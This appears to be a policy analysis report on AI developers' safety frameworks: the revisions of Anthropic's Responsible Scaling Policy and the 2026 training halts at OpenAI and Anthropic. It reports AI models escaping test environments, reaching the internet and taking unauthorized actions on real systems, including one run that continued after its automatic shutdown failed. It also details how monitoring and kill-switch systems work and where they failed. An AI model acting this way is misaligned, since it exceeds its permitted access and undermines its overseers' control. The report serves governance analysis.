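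Companies also announced strengthenings more clearly than weakenings. Under the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and the gap appears in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient reading, the gap almost vanishes, with 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings silent. Companies therefore seem about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but when they weaken a rule, they more often mention the topic without saying whether the rule got stronger or weaker. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had described progress accelerating to a rate such as twice that of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, the company removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

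### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu checked about a third of the rows individually, and further runs of Claude models tested the result. An Anthropic product therefore helped grade Anthropic, although the grades are not favorable. The models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced a change fully or only partially, with a score of about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

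This affects the lenient rate most. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. How the text is divided matters too. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announces any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49 percent. Nobody has computed the rate for other industries' standards, so it's unclear whether 64 percent is unusually bad. The safest conclusion is that someone who relies on a company's summary will miss a large share of what changed.

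Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. One is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialized organization, no one sees how all the small departures from the rules add up. Changelog writers describe the changes they set out to make, theme by theme, and overlook the individual promises that changed along the way. This would explain why so many announcements are vague, but not why they are vaguer when a promise is weakened.

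The other explanation is that organizations keep up a formal structure for outsiders while working differently inside, as sociologists such as John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson have described. Such an organization would advertise new safeguards and say less about loosened ones. Zhu thinks this explanation better fits the greater silence about weakenings than about strengthenings, but draws no conclusion about motive, since staff may simply write most about the changes they are proud of. Both explanations could be true. The comparison rests on just 54 strengthenings, so it is weaker evidence than the overall amount of silence.

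### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in September 2023, when it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. It grouped these procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly to be defined later.

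Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 as version 2.0. In the changelog, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it had removed the general sentence about pausing. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account and treats it as a leading example of silent weakening.

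This is a little harsh, because Version 2.2 kept a narrower commitment to pause. Anthropic still had to pause training if a model in pretraining looked as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. But the earlier promise had covered every safety level, while this one covered only the ASL-3 security standard.

Version 2.0 also weakened the response to a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. That ability had automatically required stronger safeguards, but it became a "checkpoint" that called for further evaluation. Anthropic also replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far from each threshold. This rightly put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but it removed tests that outsiders could have followed from one model to the next. Anthropic explained both changes in its changelog.

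The two updates in 2025 were smaller. Anthropic had once promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In version 2.1, from March, it replaced that promise with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Both the withdrawal and the new promise appear in the document's changelog, but only the new promise appears in the summary on Anthropic's web page listing the policy's versions.

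Version 2.2, released in May 2025, narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand in the same month that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and to sophisticated insiders generally. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological misuse came from large numbers of people getting around a public model's restrictions, and that a few dishonest employees added little to it. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic published a redline of the changes. But it looks awkward for a company to lower a standard just as it starts having to meet it.

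Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old requirements into what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it believes the whole industry should do. These industry-wide measures include making "a strong argument" that the most dangerous models won't cause catastrophe, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

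Three new practices in the policy were meant to make up for this. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself on these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It also promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page has so far kept a good record of Anthropic's goals, preserving the original wording of each one after the company completes or changes it. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. This is an achievement, but a company that misses a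 Roadmap goal only has to admit it, rather than stop as it was supposed to after missing an ASL requirement.

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the dangers of its models in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

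Finally, outside reviewers with nearly complete access must comment publicly on some of these reports. The policy sets sensible conditions for them, such as having no financial interest in Anthropic, and METR's reviews this year have shown that such scrutiny can be thorough. But review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both are true. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy doesn't require the company to stop, or even to wait, if they disagree.

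### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 kept some promises to wait. An appendix on competitors describes two situations in which Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed". Both apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one very soon. In version 3.0, a highly capable model meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

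| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their protection, as far as it can tell |
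| At least one of them cannot make that argument | No |
| Too little evidence to tell | It uses its best judgment |

A third commitment in the appendix applies if a rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to do as well, but it need not delay.

The appendix requires nothing in the ordinary case, a close race that includes at least one careless company. The condition that all competitors be careful also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each of four rivals independently had a 70 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be about 24 percent ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$).

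In the case where Anthropic leads, it can end the delay once it has shown that the risk is contained, or once a rival has caught up, which is unrelated to safety. Outsiders would find either delay hard to check, because its trigger is Anthropic's own belief about what competitors are doing in private. The appendix doesn't apply to a model that could help create a biological weapon but couldn't accelerate research. For such models, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 but doesn't promise to stop if they prove inadequate.

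### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change in its announcement, which never uses the word "pause". It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests but even a long laboratory trial did not clearly show how dangerous they were.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, so the company couldn't count on them to impose the same rules on everyone. Its third was that some higher-level safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research institute. RAND concluded that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and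 will probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful company stops alone, its least careful competitors will set the pace. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The third reason is the most convincing. A company that promises to stop until it does something impossible has promised to stop indefinitely, and few people at Anthropic probably meant that in 2023. The company could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was bound to meet them. It deserves some credit for considering this and rejecting it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

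The ambiguity was also real, but it was a better reason to rewrite the trigger than to remove the consequence. Anthropic had already acted on doubt alone with Claude Opus 4, when the response was manageable. It could have kept a limited halt, such as a fixed delay or a cap on the size of training runs, for cases where the evidence stayed unclear. The announcement doesn't explain why Anthropic rejected such options.

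*responsible scaling policy v3*, written by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, says one goal was to create "forcing functions". The idea was that a company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would hurry to build them, so the threat of a pause would be useful even if no pause ever happened. Anthropic reports that this worked at ASL-3, where the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The Roadmap is supposed to exert the same pressure, but it will probably exert less, since the penalty for failure is now embarrassment instead of a delayed product.

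GovAI, an AI governance research organization, cautiously sided with Anthropic. It valued the added transparency but noted that most of this transparency still depends on Anthropic's own reporting. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Four other companies revised their frameworks after February. By Zhu's count, DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, while Meta strengthened thirteen and weakened eleven. xAI strengthened ten and weakened 24, and Naver strengthened four and weakened eleven. There had been no general collapse by July. But Zhu counts every change equally, and Meta's decision to allow the release of high-risk models with mitigations surely matters more than most of its thirteen improvements.

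### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again within six weeks. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years of progress into one" could mean doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the growth in what models can do. Version 3.1 specified growth in capability. It also added that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. The company explained that this had always been true, which is correct, since a company doesn't need a policy's permission to stop its own work. Under the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Employees can infer from this that a pause is respectable, but nobody is obliged to order one.

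Anthropic described these edits as mostly clarifications, but Zhu coded four of the five material changes as weakenings. The rule on internal feedback shows how both descriptions can seem fair. Version 3.0 called for comments from "separate internal reviewers". By version 3.4, the company promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which it might also use to improve the report. The newer rule may lead to a better report, but it no longer guarantees criticism from someone other than the drafters.

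Version 3.2, in late April, was a clear improvement. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers, so Anthropic's executives no longer had the final say on either.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and the potential damage need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model now has to be more capable to reach the threshold, but the disaster can be smaller. Whether the threshold rose or fell overall depends on which change matters more in practice, and Anthropic's one-line note on the revision doesn't resolve this.

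Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December. It changed the definition of automated research again. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its old speed, this doesn't count as crossing the threshold, because Anthropic is looking for the start of runaway acceleration. The company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition seems reasonable for that purpose, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold is crossed.

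The same version reduced the staff who see complete risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Those employees are one of the policy's checks, since they can object if the public version hides too much. Anthropic also tightened the rules for the public version by requiring itself to disclose every redaction. It explained both changes in a numbered changelog and published a redline. On paper, this is close to the best practice in the industry.

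Another document may follow, on how quickly AI development should proceed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October Roadmap commits Anthropic to this framework because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### The threshold arrives

The new policy was soon tested. Anthropic had written in its share-sale filing only that it might soon meet its threshold for automated research, but it amended the filing on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, in which Anthropic says it has "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and did not claim to have seen the threshold met in current ones. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos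 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a pause if a model reached a capability level without the matching safeguards. Version 3.4 required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every close competitor was well protected. Because OpenAI and Google sell models of similar strength, Anthropic is very unlikely to have evidence that no competitor is close, and it would be difficult to establish that every close competitor is well protected.

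The text doesn't even make clear whether the compulsory outside review now applies. The policy requires it for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic has said that it crossed the threshold as a company, based on models it doesn't have yet. Someone who reads both the policy and the filing carefully still can't tell which obligations are in force, so the limit isn't legible when it is supposed to matter.

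### The charge of a broken commitment

Public criticism peaked the following week. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, released a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported on the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

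Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, also criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Both criticisms came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when they were likely to get the most attention.

Whether Anthropic broke a commitment depends partly on what counts as one. On a narrow view, it repealed the promise without breaking it, because it didn't train a model in violation of a rule that was in force. The company had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the rule openly under its own procedure before it reached the higher safety levels.

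Critics reply, with good reason, that people rely on a promise to stop because it is supposed to hold when stopping becomes expensive. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of its promise, and governments and journalists treated it as evidence that companies could regulate themselves. If Anthropic may withdraw the promise as soon as it foresees having to keep it, the promise was weak evidence of what the company would do. It is also hard to see how Anthropic can keep the 2024 Seoul pledge it accepted while declining to commit to stopping unilaterally.

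Anthropic's defenders can reply that the alternative was worse. If it had kept the old wording and reinterpreted it under pressure, nobody could have identified the day the promise ended. GovAI's preference for honesty applies here. Anthropic also hasn't given up on limits as such. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and proposes principles for legislation. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic delayed its next model, as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported.

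These replies answer the charge of bad faith better than the charge of unreliability. A company can be sincere about safety, explain itself well and even stop voluntarily without giving outsiders any way to predict when it will stop next.

### The open removal and the unannounced edits

Anthropic removed its pause promise openly enough that a thousand people objected by name. But Version 3.0, the largest revision of the policy, has no redline marking the changes, while five of the other seven do. Its changelog entry calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Zhu counted 86 material changes and 14,274 words of explanation from Anthropic, which listed three items separately. Anthropic clearly announced 28 of the changes, mentioned the general area of another 31, and left out the other 27 completely.

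One of the 27 ended a promise to keep a list of abilities that looked dangerous but didn't have a threshold yet. The list would have shown outsiders what the company was worried about before it had to act. Anthropic also moved its plans for independent security audits into its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for legal requirements, without telling readers of the policy where they had gone. The old text described sampling of security controls and tests by well-known outside experts. The new text is shorter and states that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic has since removed three earlier versions of the framework from its website, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

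Anthropic also dropped a requirement to carry out a full assessment whenever a model had four times the effective compute of the last one. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic announced its new schedule of reports every three to six months but not that it had removed this requirement. The change matters most when progress is fast, because a company could then pass a fourfold increase well before its next report was due.

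Few people would probably sign a public statement about an audit clause, but these smaller provisions would have let outsiders see whether Anthropic was keeping its larger promises. They may have been poor rules, and some of their replacements may turn out better, but readers who didn't know about the changes couldn't argue for or against them.

An earlier, unannounced edit also made the open removal look smaller. When Anthropic explained in February 2026 why it would give up the commitments in version 2.2, it had already narrowed its general promise of 2023 to one about security. Zhu found no mention of that edit in the company's account. Anyone who compared only the latest two versions started from the weakened text and underestimated how much had changed since the original.

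Zhu proposes that companies be required to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it loosens or tightens the policy. A redline would satisfy this mechanically, but a company could bury an important edit among dozens of trivial ones, so a list that labels each change would be more useful. Northfield could add one sentence to its clause on amendments: "With each new version, we will list every commitment we have changed, state whether we have weakened it, and show the 2023 wording beside the new one."

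## What happened when developers did stop in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on stronger models. Most of these halts followed a security incident rather than a test result, and the companies' written policies played a fairly small part. The public usually learned of a halt after it had begun, and in some cases after most of the work had resumed.

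The table covers four episodes. Anthropic's restrictions on testing and training from July to October share a column because they had similar causes.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July to October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might be Critical | A model in training reached the internet | Models acted on real systems during tests | No incident; a decision to require better security and alignment |
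| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Some hacking tests and riskier training; later, live internet access in internal evaluations | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | ChatGPT and the public API | Less risky training | Sales of current models |
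| Who decided | OpenAI, naming no one | OpenAI, naming no one | Anthropic, naming no one | Anthropic; its chief executive announced it |
| Public learned | 18 August | 25 September | 1 September and 9 October | 30 November |
| Restart condition | Secure environments; for the largest run, "more evidence of alignment" | A verified fix and more attack tests | For training, manual review or better monitoring | A "higher standard", and not before January |
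| Cost | Two weeks of training; extra monitoring | Up to 11 days; one abandoned run | Several weeks of riskier training | At least six weeks; over 100 staff moved |
| What followed | Astra designated Critical | Offline training | Most training resumed by September | Start due in January |

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped the frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work item by item. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.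 It used that time to extend its monitoring and to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. On 21 August OpenAI was still studying what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment", according to Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026). The summary of Heath's earlier article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), describes OpenAI as having paused "frontier training efforts", which makes the halt seem broader than it was.

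OpenAI didn't give dates for the two weeks. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, put the company's first halt in July, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, put it in August, though they may have meant different parts of it. OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense on 18 August, so they probably began by 4 August.

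OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the training that didn't happen, which may well have been larger.

The August pause falls well short of a visible stop. OpenAI hadn't announced in advance that a break-in would lead to a halt, and outsiders learned of the two-week pause only after it ended. The company said roughly which training had stopped, but offered no evidence beyond its own account. It resumed some work after meeting new security requirements, which an inspector could have checked. Its condition for resuming the largest run was only "more evidence of alignment", which is vague.

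### Did the Astra judgement cause the halt?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt to development when a model reaches Critical capability. Forlini reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a Critical hacking risk, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that point, which would make the August pause an application of this requirement. OpenAI's own post was more cautious, saying only that on 7 August the company had judged that Astra "may have" reached that level.

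OpenAI could not rule out its highest risk level, so it applied its strictest security requirements to all work on Astra and to other work related to hacking. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, which it had previously required only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. Astra work that met the new standard continued. A "significant number" of other tasks stayed paused until OpenAI could move them into more secure environments, and it gave safety research priority.

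Anthropic had treated doubt in much the same way when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, but OpenAI's response was more disruptive because it interrupted training. OpenAI then ran further tests and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. By then it was already describing the safeguards it would release the model with.

The Astra judgement probably did not start the two-week pause. If the pause began by 4 August, it came at least three days before the judgement, although OpenAI may have had earlier hints about the model. The pause also covered the latest models intended for release, not only Astra. The framework has no provision for a two-week stop after a break-in. Altman's reason for holding back the largest run concerned how models behave, not the capabilities that the Critical threshold covers.

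The framework seems to have had more influence on the security requirements. OpenAI tightened its controls when it suspected that Astra had reached a named risk level. In effect, it applied the framework's rule on safeguards during development before it was sure that the rule covered Astra.

It is much less clear whether the halt clause ever took effect. If doubt was enough to trigger it, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had specified adequate safeguards, but some training continued. If the clause required a firm finding, it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI had already specified safeguards, so the halt may have ended as soon as it began. OpenAI didn't say which reading it used. The decision to stop therefore looks mostly ad hoc, and the same framework might produce a different result next time.

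### The September halt

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described its new controls, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model had no way onto the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through.

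A failed assumption in a safety case is a better reason to halt than a general feeling that the risks have grown, because the company no longer has an argument that the work is safe. If a company published these assumptions before training, outsiders would know which events required it to stop.

The incident also exposed weaknesses in the restart after August. OpenAI had designed its new controls so that a single compromised task or service could not give a model access to the internet, but a single gap in filtering was enough to do so. The monitoring worked quickly, though, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the newspaper 北京商报 (2026).

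The attempt to stop the model went badly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A procedure OpenAI had published in August required staff to pause such an activity within 30 minutes unless they could establish that the alarm was false. If that rule covered this run, staff stopped it about two hours late.

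OpenAI says the halt lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider pause may have been shorter. OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently" decided on the wider pause, and Condon reported that the company decided this on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents involving its agents. If so, only the affected run stopped on the 20th, and the wider pause lasted about six days.

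The public learned of the halt on 25 September, five days after the incident. Northfield's rewritten clause would have required an announcement within two days of the halt. Still, unlike in August, people heard about the halt while it was in force. OpenAI also announced in advance that it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run more attack tests on the system. These are specific tasks, although OpenAI itself decided when it had completed them.

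ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so customers couldn't tell that anything had stopped. Outsiders also couldn't tell which models were covered by the phrase "our most capable models". The largest run from August presumably had to stay stopped too, if it had started by then.

OpenAI abandoned the run in which the model escaped and planned a new one with more alignment training, although the old run had already penalized this kind of escape. Abandoning a run wastes the computing power that went into it, but it probably reduces the temptation to declare a model safe because so much money has gone into it.

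On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published its call for safety documentation before training runs. The fuller technical account of its new training environments came on 23 October, so anyone who wanted to judge the evidence for restarting had to wait until 22 days after work had resumed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

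This episode came closest of the four to a visible stop. It had a specific cause, a stated scope and a restart condition that the company announced before it was met. But it had no trigger fixed in advance and no outside evidence that the work had stopped.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built better ways to stop its models. In the monitoring it announced in August, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in this system. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that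 the alarm is false. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, since doubt leads to a pause. But "expected to" is softer wording than some of the reporting used. Nolan described the pause as automatic, while in OpenAI's account people had to order it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored (the computing power models use to produce output), though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. If the company monitored half of its internal inference, its total internal inference compute would rise by about 10 percent. OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring is a continuing cost, so it's probably a better sign of how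 much the company is willing to spend on safety.

The September failure showed that an alert is of limited use if nobody can stop the model. In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system tracks research jobs across the company and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how it works:

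1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software stores permissions briefly instead of rechecking them each time. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. In November this protection covered all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company was extending it to other research.

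The refusal by default is the most valuable part of this design, because in September the model kept running when the shutdown failed. The 35-second stop time matters less than it might seem to, because it is only about 1 percent of the hour that detection and human judgement can together take under the August rules. OpenAI has removed the human delay in one important case. A training job now stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

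OpenAI now requires safety reviews before staff use a model and again before its release. This also limits how far a mistake can spread, because a model that wrongly passes the first review reaches only the staff. These measures make it easier for OpenAI to stop a model once it has decided to, but they don't require it to make that decision, and outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how fast the measures work.

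### Anthropic's partial pauses

While OpenAI was explaining its August pause, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had already stopped some of its work. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after three incidents disclosed in July, and had briefly paused its own tests too. It had also stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

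The incidents involved Claude models that took unauthorized actions on real systems during security tests. In one case, an outside tester's setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In another, the UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic's two positions may be compatible. It had argued that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate reason to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, and it may have regarded these pauses as repairs. But anyone who relied on its August statement, including a rival deciding whether to stay stopped, would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was training as usual. An undisclosed halt can therefore weaken other companies' restraint even if it makes the halted work safer.

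By 1 September most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the test environments. It built a system that scans what a model is doing, blocks apparent attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

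Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This is a good restart condition because it depends on finished work instead of a date. However, only Anthropic could see whether a team had met it. The move shouldn't count as a drawback of the summer pause, because Nolan reports that it began in April, before the July disclosures.

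On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This suspension had an unusually clear scope. "All internal evaluations" leaves much less room for argument than "higher-risk environments", and an inspector could check compliance by looking for an evaluation that was still connected. People outside Anthropic can't do that, so they couldn't tell whether the company observed the suspension or when it ended. The summer pauses were even harder to follow, because outsiders learned of them only after most of the training had restarted.

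### A delay without an incident

Nolan quotes Roon, a popular pseudonymous AI commentator, who welcomed the summer pauses but hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run fits that description, because no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and better security for its model weights than it then had (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

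Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the delay didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that the delay was therefore only one of several sacrifices. The staff moves may be the most convincing of these, because more than 100 people would know if the company had made the moves up.

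Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half of it. But the company could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning and keep improving its methods for the January run. If it uses the time well, it will have lost less than six weeks of progress.

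Anthropic's written policy rarely requires a delay, so the company very probably did all of this voluntarily. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that it should slow down enough to be safe.

The delay was less effective as a visible stop than its motive would suggest. It had no trigger that outsiders could have anticipated. Anthropic announced it at the end of November, the month training was supposed to begin, and the public hadn't known about that plan. An ordinary engineering delay of the same length would have looked the same from outside.

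Amodei named a standard and an approximate date but didn't describe a test for whether the company had met the standard. "At least six weeks" allows for a longer wait. If training does start in January, outsiders won't know whether the security is good enough.

### What rivals did, and what nobody could check

By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed a pause. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the more than 1,100 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Some in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. The companies themselves cited incidents and security, so the letter may have made it easier to stop without being the main reason.

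Neither company matched the other's halts in any organized way. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning before OpenAI stopped in September. When Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), but did not match the delay. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The US government didn't ask them to accept that disadvantage. In the week of OpenAI's second halt, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

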